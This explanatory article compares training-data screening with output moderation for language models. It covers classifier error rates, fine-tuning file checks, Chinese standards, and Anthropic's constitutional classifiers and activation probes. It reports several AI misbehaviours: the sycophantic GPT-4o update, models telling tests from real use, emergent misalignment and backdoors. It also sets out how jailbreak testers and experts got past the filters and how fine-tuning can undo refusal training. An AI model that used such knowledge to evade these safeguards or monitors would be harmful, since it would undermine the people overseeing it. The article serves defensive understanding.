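# Screening training data and moderating model outputs: what each catches and what each misses

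## What can each check see?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and increasingly carries out tasks on a computer, using patterns learned from a very large set of examples. These examples shape what the model can do and how it tends to behave. A developer that wants to prevent harm can therefore screen the training data, which means inspecting the examples and removing or blocking bad ones before or during training. It can also moderate the model's outputs, which means inspecting what the finished model writes and does in use, and blocking or reporting anything harmful. Between these two checks, someone can test how the trained model behaves before it is released.

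The checks often use the same tool, a classifier, which is a model that assigns content to a category such as harmful or harmless. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) surveys the safety tools available to people who build on openly released models, and its tables put filtering live traffic and cleaning datasets in a single column. The checks differ mostly in when they use the classifier, which determines what content it can examine.

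### How a model learns, and from whose data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs a huge, general collection of text or images through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) whenever the model guesses wrongly, usually about what comes next in the case of text. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and more than a billion images. The material came from public web archives, the company's own web crawler, licensed and private collections, printed texts, users who allowed the use of their chats, and other AI models. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens, so the developer inspects the collection by machine. Outsiders can inspect very little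 of it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found vague and incomplete entries among the 80 summaries it collected for its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The EU's AI Office verifies that a developer has filled in the form correctly but does not check individual works, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*.

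Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers do it themselves, using example answers written by people or other AI systems, and some also sell it as a service. A tutoring company, for example, might upload 5,000 old support chats between its staff and pupils and get back a version of the model that answers in its house style. The customer supplies the data and the developer runs the training, so both can inspect the file, though the developer can do so only as far as contract and privacy rules permit. Five thousand examples are enough to matter, even after ten trillion tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

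In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training material. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. Some ratings come from people, including users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer. The developer can inspect the prompts, the rating rules and the model's attempts, but nobody can read all the training material beforehand because the model has not written it yet.

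### Where the checks stand

Training-data screening is the earliest check. No model has learned from the data yet, so whoever runs the screen can't observe any behaviour and has to guess from the examples, such as a chat or a web page, what a model would learn from them. But screening can keep the model from learning something at all, which neither of the later checks can do. How hard a mistake is to fix depends heavily on the stage. If a bad chat slips into the tutoring company's file and someone notices a week later, they can delete it and train again on the other 4,999. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that in pretraining, a faulty filter may come to light only at the end of a long training run, and the developer may then have to start again. A filter can also remove too much. The paper describes one that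 used less than 1% of the computing power of the training itself, but discarded many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones.

The model test comes after training and before release. Testers observe the model's real behaviour, but only on the prompts they thought to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become better at telling a test from real use. A test also stops nothing unless somebody acts on the result, so *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, classes testing as a governance measure that informs release decisions.

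OpenAI has described a case in which its checks before launch missed a fault. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it launched the update. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday, saw the problem clearly by Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback that took about a day. A fault missed at this stage reaches every user at once, while a false alarm delays the launch.

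Output moderation uses a filter to check each response during live use, and often the user's request as well, before the response reaches the user. If the model acts on a computer, the developer can also monitor its actions. Blocking an answer leaves the model just as able to write it again. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how developers can warn users who keep triggering the filter, restrict their accounts or ban them. A single error is small, such as one harmful answer that gets through or one pupil who gets no help with a legitimate question. The developer can also fix the filter for everyone without retraining the model. But errors recur every day, and determined attackers sometimes defeat the filters. Monitoring also reduces users' privacy somewhat.

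### One file of support chats

Suppose a staff member insults a pupil in 50 of the tutoring company's 5,000 chats. Anyone who opens one of those chats will see the insult, and a classifier for abusive language will probably flag most of them.

The other 4,950 chats are polite, and in nearly all of them the staff reassure the pupil, which is much of their job. Nobody in the file marks an exercise. The fine-tuned model might still carry the habit of reassurance over into mathematics and warmly congratulate a pupil who writes that (x + 3)² equals x² + 9. Someone reading the file would not detect this problem, because every reassuring line was appropriate in context. A reviewer who knows some algebra would notice it immediately in the model's answer, since the 6x term is missing, but a filter for insults and threats would let the answer through. It is hard to tell in advance whether this file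 would have this effect, but researchers have documented stranger transfers, including emergent misalignment, in which training on data with a narrow flaw leads to broad bad behaviour.

Now suppose the staff unintentionally steered pupils with some surnames towards the advanced course and pupils with other surnames towards remedial lessons. Each chat reads like sensible advice, and so does each answer from the model trained on the chats. The harm is that the advice differs by surname, which a reader can't see by looking at one item at a time.

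Something close to this may already have happened in schools. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, asked AI teacher assistants from Google and MagicSchool to write behaviour plans for struggling pupils. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that the assistants recommended more punitive measures for hypothetical pupils with Black-coded names. Teachers easily miss subtle flaws like this, according to Education Week (2025). A teacher who asks for one child's plan has no second plan to compare it with. Privacy International's entry under the same title as Chalkbeat's article records that the companies said they could not reproduce the result, so it is unclear how large or stable the effect was.

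A model test can expose such a pattern if someone thinks to send the model the same request several hundred times, changing only the name, and compare the answers. A count across all 5,000 chats might expose it too. Screening each training example on its own will not expose it, and neither will filtering each answer on its own.

### Counting the errors

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a check flags. If a screen flags 40 of the 50 insulting chats, its detection rate is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags. If the screen also flags 99 of the 4,950 harmless chats, perhaps because pupils quoted rude lines from novels they were studying, its false positive rate is 2%.

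Of the provider's 139 flagged chats, 99 (71%) are harmless, even though both figures seem respectable. This tends to happen whenever harm is rare. Engineers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful (here 40 out of 139, or 29%). They usually call the detection rate "recall".

Output moderation applies to far more items. If the tutoring model gives 100,000 answers a day and 100 of them are harmful, a filter with the same rates stops 80 of the harmful answers and blocks 1,998 harmless ones.

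Most classifiers give each item a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful items (a higher detection rate) but also flags more harmless ones (a higher false positive rate). AUROC measures how well a check ranks harmful items above harmless ones, without depending on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

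If a check scores two harmful chats at 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a harmful chat with a harmless one. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the harmful chat scores higher. The chat at 0.9 outscores all three harmless chats and the chat at 0.4 outscores two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare harm is, so a check with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when few chats are harmful.

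All these measures assume that someone has already sorted the items into harmful and harmless. That is easy for the insults but impossible for the steering by surname, because no single chat can fairly be labeled harmful. A screen could therefore score 100% on every measure and still miss the pattern.

### Knowledge, content and dispositions

The insults are an example of harmful content, which is material that is bad in itself. François and colleagues include hate, defamation and encouragement of self-harm in this category. The false praise for bad algebra comes from a bad disposition, a general tendency in a model's behaviour, such as dishonesty or flattery, that may show in answers with no offensive words. Dangerous knowledge is what would let the model help someone do serious damage, for instance with a pathogen. The tutoring file contains none, but the underlying model may have learned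 plenty in pretraining, often from respectable sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of virology papers, which can make a model more useful both to virologists and to people who want to misuse biology.

Screening works better against some of these than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the experiments so far that removing the data of a whole scientific field can build a durable safeguard into a model, but filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, does not. A plausible reason is that a model that never trained on documents about a pathogen has little from which to reconstruct detailed knowledge of it, whereas flattery is common throughout human writing. Some knowledge is also hard to separate from its good uses. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can remove the skills for attacking computer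 systems without removing the skills for defending them.

### When the weights are public

The tutoring company in the example rents a model that runs on the developer's computers, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can run or change it without the developer's checks. The developer can't enforce output moderation on such a model, because the filter is a separate piece of software between the model and the user. For example, Anthropic has released one set of weights in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public, and only Fable 5 came with the additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. People who download a model's weights decide for themselves whether to run a filter, and Casper and colleagues call such filters "trivial" to disable.

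Once a developer releases a model's weights, it also can no longer see what people do with the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The developer cannot withdraw the model either. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

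The effects of data screening persist because they are in the model's weights, so deleting a filter does not add the missing knowledge. Someone would have to teach it to the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that assembling good enough training material could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert effort, which makes this harder but does not rule it out. Tse and colleagues note that even if screening kept dangerous information out of training, a model can still use that information when it is supplied at run time, for example through a search tool.

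If the tutoring company downloaded an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on its own machines, the model's developer would see neither the 5,000 chats nor any of the answers. The company would have to screen the chats, test the fine-tuned model and moderate the answers itself, or go without those checks.

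## How is training data screened in practice?

Developers usually screen pretraining data in stages, starting with the steps that take the least computation. They decide which sources to collect from, delete duplicates, compare files with lists of known illegal material, apply keyword lists and other simple rules, and then run classifiers on what remains. A classifier that takes a hundredth of a second per web page would need about 78 years to process 245 billion pages on one processor, so it makes sense to remove duplicates first.

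### From 245 billion pages to a training set

Reflection, an AI company, started with that many raw pages when it built its open-weight model Beam. The pages came from outside providers and from a selected part of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the filtering in some detail. Choosing sources is the bluntest step, because a developer who excludes a forum for its abusive threads also loses its advice on repairing bicycles.

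To find exact duplicates, Reflection computed a hash of each page's text, a short string of characters that a fixed formula derives from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and a computer can compare hashes much faster than whole pages. Removing the duplicates left 97 billion documents, about 40% of the original number. Reflection considers this step partly a safety measure, because a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times in its training data, and that text might include somebody's home address.

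Reflection then sorted the documents by subject and filtered each subject separately. The table shows how much text was left after each stage. It leaves out non-English pages, which went through a similar but separate process.

| Stage | Text left (trillions of tokens) | Share removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by subject | 111.0 | – |
| Removing near-duplicates | 52.7 | 53% |
| Simple rules | 19.5 | 63% |
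| Classifiers | 9.7 | 50% |

Simple rules filter documents by surface features, such as document length, average word length, or the presence of listed keywords. Keyword lists are fast, and anyone can see why a list caught a page, but a list of sexual terms will catch a clinic's advice on contraception along with pornography. Other surface rules also remove useful text. Reflection calculated that one widely used set of rules would have removed 80–88% of the text in the mathematics, code and science collections it kept, presumably because a page of equations doesn't look much like ordinary prose.

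To choose better rules, Reflection had a language model rate the quality of several thousand sampled documents per subject on a scale from 0 to 4. It then calculated each rule's efficiency, which is the rise in the average score divided by the share of text the rule removes. A rule that raises the average from 2.0 to 2.1 by removing 20% of the text has an efficiency of 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Removing text at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Before adopting a promising rule, Reflection inspected the documents it would remove.

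The last stage used classifiers that Reflection trained on a language model's judgements of several hundred thousand documents. On ordinary English web pages, its main classifier had an AUROC of 0.949 at predicting which pages the language model would keep. Two popular public classifiers scored 0.595 and 0.664. On a small set of deliberately difficult cases, such as well-written documents about taboo subjects, one of the public classifiers scored 0.517, barely better than chance.

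Nearly all of this filtering is for quality, but a well-written page can still be harmful. For safety, Reflection also filtered out sexual content and removed sensitive personal information. Its account gives no error rates for those two filters, so outsiders can't tell how often, for example, sex education is mistaken for pornography. It does report that its filter for blank pages in scanned documents catches 96.5% of them and wrongly discards 0.06% of good pages. The company plans to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", which suggests that Beam's filters, unlike some experimental ones, did not specifically target dangerous scientific knowledge.

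### Matching known illegal images

Hashes can also identify illegal files. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes of images they have confirmed to be child sexual abuse material, and a developer can check a dataset against them without anyone looking at the pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so developers also use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image.

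In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used this method on LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with captions. Developers had trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel combined hash matching with classifiers and a search for images similar to known child abuse images. He found more than 3,200 entries that he suspected linked to such images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

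That is roughly one suspected image in 1.8 million. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.06%, as low as that of Reflection's blank-page filter, would wrongly flag about 3.5 million of the harmless images in LAION-5B. Hash matching produces almost no false positives, but it detects only images that somebody has already found, confirmed and added to a database. It also can't check an image whose link has stopped working. Thiel's other methods could find some of the images missing from the databases, but his total is still best read as a minimum.

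LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 fewer links. The cleaning did not change models that had already been trained on the old version.

Hash matching doesn't help much with most harmful text, because people can reword it endlessly. If a staff member at the tutoring company insults a pupil in a support chat, no database will contain a hash of that chat.

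### A customer's file at Microsoft and OpenAI

Fine-tuning files are small enough for a provider to run a classifier on every example. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* that providers screen these files because a few harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and customers may upload such examples by accident. After researchers demonstrated the problem, OpenAI, Google and other large providers began filtering uploaded files.

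Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes how Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, screened training data for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as of November 2025. If the tutoring company uploaded its 5,000 chats, an automatic check would look for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training started. If the check found harmful content above a set severity, the whole job would fail. The company would receive a message listing the categories found but, judging by Microsoft's sample, not the offending chats. It would not be charged for the failed job, but it would have to find and fix those chats itself before trying again.

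Customers can't change the thresholds, which prevents them from switching the check off. But this could cause problems for some legitimate users, such as a charity that wants to train a model on crisis-line transcripts, which often discuss self-harm.

If the file passes, Azure trains the model, then simulates conversations with it and measures how often its answers contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model.

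OpenAI follows the same sequence of checking the file, training the model, testing it and releasing it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for the model test, including hate, advice on committing crimes, instructions for self-harm, and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed.

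The list of categories determines what the test can find. OpenAI's list includes harassment involving violence or serious harm but has no category for plain rudeness, so a tutoring model that calls pupils stupid might pass. A model that praises wrong algebra might also pass, since neither company lists dishonesty or flattery. Azure's category of hate and fairness sounds closer to the steering by surname, but no single answer reveals that steering. Both companies leave some of the testing to the customer. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests, though it planned to close its evaluation tool on 30 November 2026 and recommended that they move to Promptfoo.

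OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use a fine-tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will be retired on 14 January 2027. Some of these customers may switch to open-weight models, and then no provider will check their training files.

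### How often are the file checks wrong?

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI gives a detection rate or a false positive rate when describing its file check. The best available evidence comes from researchers' tests of similar moderation tools on public datasets.

*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) comes closest to testing how well screening works in practice. It took 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and tested whether five moderation tools could filter them out before fine-tuning. The best tool, GPT-4o used as a classifier, caught 1,108 of the harmful questions (74%) and missed 392. The tools judged only the questions, so checking the answers too might catch more. Still, 392 is a lot of harmful examples to miss if a few can do damage.

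Older results show how much such figures depend on the dataset. *Legilimens* (2024) reports the errors of several moderation tools, including the one OpenAI offers developers.

| Dataset | Harmful items missed by OpenAI's tool | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.8% | 55.3% |
| HateXplain | 12.3% | 47.8% |
| Jigsaw | 34.8% | 10.6% |
| OIG-Safety | 62.4% | 0.1% |
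| BeaverTails | 81.0% | 6.8% |

On the two hate-speech datasets at the top, the tool caught most of the harmful items but also flagged about half of the harmless ones. On BeaverTails, which covers many kinds of harm, it missed four out of five harmful answers. This is probably partly because each dataset's labellers had their own definition of harmful, while OpenAI's tool follows OpenAI's definition.

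The other tools in the comparison were just as uneven. BeaverDam-7B missed only 8.1% of the harmful answers in BeaverTails, a dataset it was trained on, but it missed 71.1% in OIG-Safety. Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta, missed 13.6% of the harmful items in one dataset and 91.9% in another. Customers therefore learn little from a provider's single error rate for its file check unless their files resemble the test data.

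Newer tools still have this problem. *FanarGuard* (2025) compares filters by their F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1. Four of the filters scored between 0.71 and 0.78 on the BeaverTails dataset. If a filter with a score of 0.78 had equal precision and detection rate, it would miss 22% of the harmful items, and 22% of its flags would be wrong. One of the four scored 0.85 on the HarmBench dataset but 0.47 on WildGuard.

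### Developers who say their files were clean

Some customers complain of the opposite error. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes running every example through the public moderation tool before uploading the file. The tool flagged none of them, or "hardly anything", as the post says later, but OpenAI still rejected the file. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports a similar experience after setting the public tool to flag anything that scored above 0.001, an extremely strict threshold. OpenAI had accepted the same file for fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older model.

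These rejections may be false alarms, but the posts aren't enough to show that. A clean result from the public tool is weak evidence that a file is harmless, given how much the tool missed in 2024 (both developers used a later version, which may be better). OpenAI's file check may also test for something else. The rejection message says the file may contain "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" or may be one that "attempts to create model outputs" that violate them. The second reason seems to be about what the file would teach, which a tool that scores one example at a time could miss entirely.

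A third complaint, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, is about the model test and is harder to dismiss. The developer was training a model to plan data analysis. An earlier model had passed OpenAI's test, but a new one trained on the same data with the same settings failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. The fault appears to have been OpenAI's, and it seems to have wasted a harmless customer's time.

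The posts show that customers can't reliably predict OpenAI's decision with OpenAI's own public tool, and that the rejection message gives a customer with a legitimate file very little information for fixing the problem. They don't show how common false alarms are, because people whose files go through have no reason to post about it and readers can't inspect the rejected files.

### Pass marks in China and the EU's code

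China has set numerical pass marks for training data and model outputs. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public and lists 31 kinds of risk. These include incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy, so safety under the standard is partly political.

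Before collecting data, a company must randomly sample each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check after collection, then filter all the training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks. For keyword filtering, the standard's reference method is a list of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week.

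The standard also describes how to check the result. For each type of data, such as text or images, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be free of them. The standard does not explain why the threshold is higher for software, but software probably overlooks some problems that people notice. A company could also use the same classifier to filter its data and to check the filtering, and the check would then miss whatever the filter had missed.

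A manual sample of 4,000 items can pass with up to 160 bad ones. A sample this size can estimate the overall share of bad material to within about one percentage point, but it will almost always miss very rare material. If illegal images were as rare as the suspected ones in LAION-5B, only about one in 450 such samples would contain any.

For outputs, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of those risks. This figure isn't comparable to the 96% for training data, because the questions are designed to elicit risky answers, while the training items are a random sample. The standard also requires the model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history.

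The output marks apply to what the model itself writes, before any other software processes it, so they measure the model rather than how well a filter works in live use. The standard requires companies to check what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means, but it does not set a detection rate for those checks.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, already had the same pass marks for sources, training data, outputs and refusals. The 2025 standard adds regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a user supplies a particular trigger. The 2024 document told companies to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company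 set the number.

It is uncertain how closely companies follow any of this. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, notes that Chinese companies are rushing to develop new models and may not follow the guidelines. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) gives examples of safety measures for the most capable models, including filtering and cleaning training data, and monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, but it sets no minimum standard for either.

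## How are outputs moderated, and what do the filters miss?

An output filter has less time than a file check, only a fraction of a second for each piece of text, because the user is waiting. People can also reword a blocked request and try again. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate filters on requests and responses as standard for the most capable ("frontier") models.

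### From the question to the answer

Suppose a pupil asks the tutoring model why potassium reacts violently with water. Before the model answers, a classifier scores the question, and the system blocks it if the score is above the threshold. This question is ordinary school chemistry, so it should pass.

The model then starts writing, and another classifier scores the answer as it appears. Waiting for the whole answer would give the classifier more information, but the pupil would see nothing until the answer was finished. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained its output classifier to estimate, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold, so one bad estimate anywhere in a long answer is enough to cause a false alarm. If the threshold is 0.6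 and the estimates run 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, the answer stops at the third token, even if the rest would have been fine.

A classifier that sees only the answer also has trouble with replies like "Yes, twice as much", which could be about sugar or a medicine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 paper, therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

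Developers differ in what they do when a filter fires. Anthropic's Fable models usually pass the request to a less capable model, so the user still gets some answer. OpenAI may hold back the answer to a user it finds suspicious while it runs extra checks. If the answer fails those checks, OpenAI stops the request before the user sees any of it.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

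score = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In other words, the probe takes a weighted sum and turns it into something like a probability.

A probe that reads the model's activations adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute them anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many. A single odd word can make a probe's score jump, so the researchers averaged scores over 16 tokens during training and kept a running average in live use.

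The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a set of some 7,000 exchanges from human testers, nearly matching a separate text classifier built on a small language model. It raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. But the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them worked better than combining two text classifiers.

Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, has reported a similar advantage in cybersecurity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks of text from AI agents at work. It caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks in a test, against 72.7% for a monitor that had another language model, Kimi K3, read the text. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the system's output by only 0.6%. The researchers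 set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, which is far too many for automatic blocking. At that setting, the probe makes more sense for choosing what to examine next.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly one on a few

Most traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on all of it would waste compute. Developers can arrange their filters in a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

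Cunningham and colleagues built a system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe screens every exchange and passes some to a text classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

For exchanges that are checked a second time, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A positive raw score leans towards harmful and a negative one towards harmless. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier's score narrowly outweighs the probe's.

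Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only leads to a check by the better classifier. Its misses are more serious because they never reach that classifier. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, but the lower it is, the less computation the probe saves.

### Training a filter from written rules

Anthropic calls its filters "constitutional" because their training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-English rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful.

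Sharma and colleagues gave these rules to a language model without safety training, which wrote requests and answers for every category. They made more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known attack styles. They also had a model invent new attacks, and mixed in a large pool of harmless text so that the classifier would learn what ordinary use looks like.

With this method, a developer can change a filter's scope by changing the rules and generating new examples. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It later rewrote the constitution to allow harmless uses and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 isn't yet much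 use to professional biologists.

### What Anthropic measured in 2025

The best-known figures from the 2025 paper come from different versions of the filter, and it is easy to run them together.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The plausible range is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, which is why the paper's abstract gives the figure as "over 3,000". Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and refusing that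 much makes attacks much easier to resist.

A later version was practical enough to use, but it covered only chemical weapons and its results came from automated tests. It blocked over 95% of attacks of types it hadn't been trained on, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic when applied to the full range of weapons.

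Sharma and colleagues also compared the parts of the system on a sample of the human testers' attacks. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the filter on requests produced most of the improvement, reducing this to 2%, and adding the filter on answers as well reduced it to 0.5%.

### What changed in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with three newer ones. They counted a weakness as serious if a single technique got substantial answers to more than five of eight target questions.

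| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and convincing. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the compute used by the older filter, not of the compute used to run the model. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper suggests by contrasting its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the paper's own comparison. Real attacks are rare, so most of the remaining refusals could be false alarms.

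The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. Even if the two designs were equally strong, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each attempt is independent. The target questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The final design is probably stronger, but one weakness is very little evidence.

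Experts working outside the reward programme still defeated the cascade of two text classifiers on the full range of questions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Newer tests, and filters that were off

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of a similar two-stage filter against cyberattacks, carried out by two firms under contract to Anthropic. Gray Swan, a security firm, used an automated attacker to seek information on 200 topics and got something useful on two. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. These tests give little indication of how the filter would hold up against an attacker with months to work. Anthropic is also automating attacks on its own filters. In October 2026 it said it had met a goal, set out in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal system at least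 as good at finding weaknesses in its weapons filters as all the participants in its reward programmes combined.

After a jailbreak incident involving Fable 5, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Quartz (2026) reports. The draft scale rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic gives the example of a technique that makes a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The technique would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

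Some moderation failures are unrelated to the classifier's judgement, so its detection rate in tests doesn't measure them. During the 2025 human tests, a software error let participants read up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A much larger lapse came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

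Anthropic doesn't treat the problem as solved. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

### Reviewing accounts later

A live filter must decide immediately, but a provider can also examine conversations later with slower, more capable tools. By May 2025, Anthropic was supplementing its live classifiers with more powerful ones to detect attacks after they happened.

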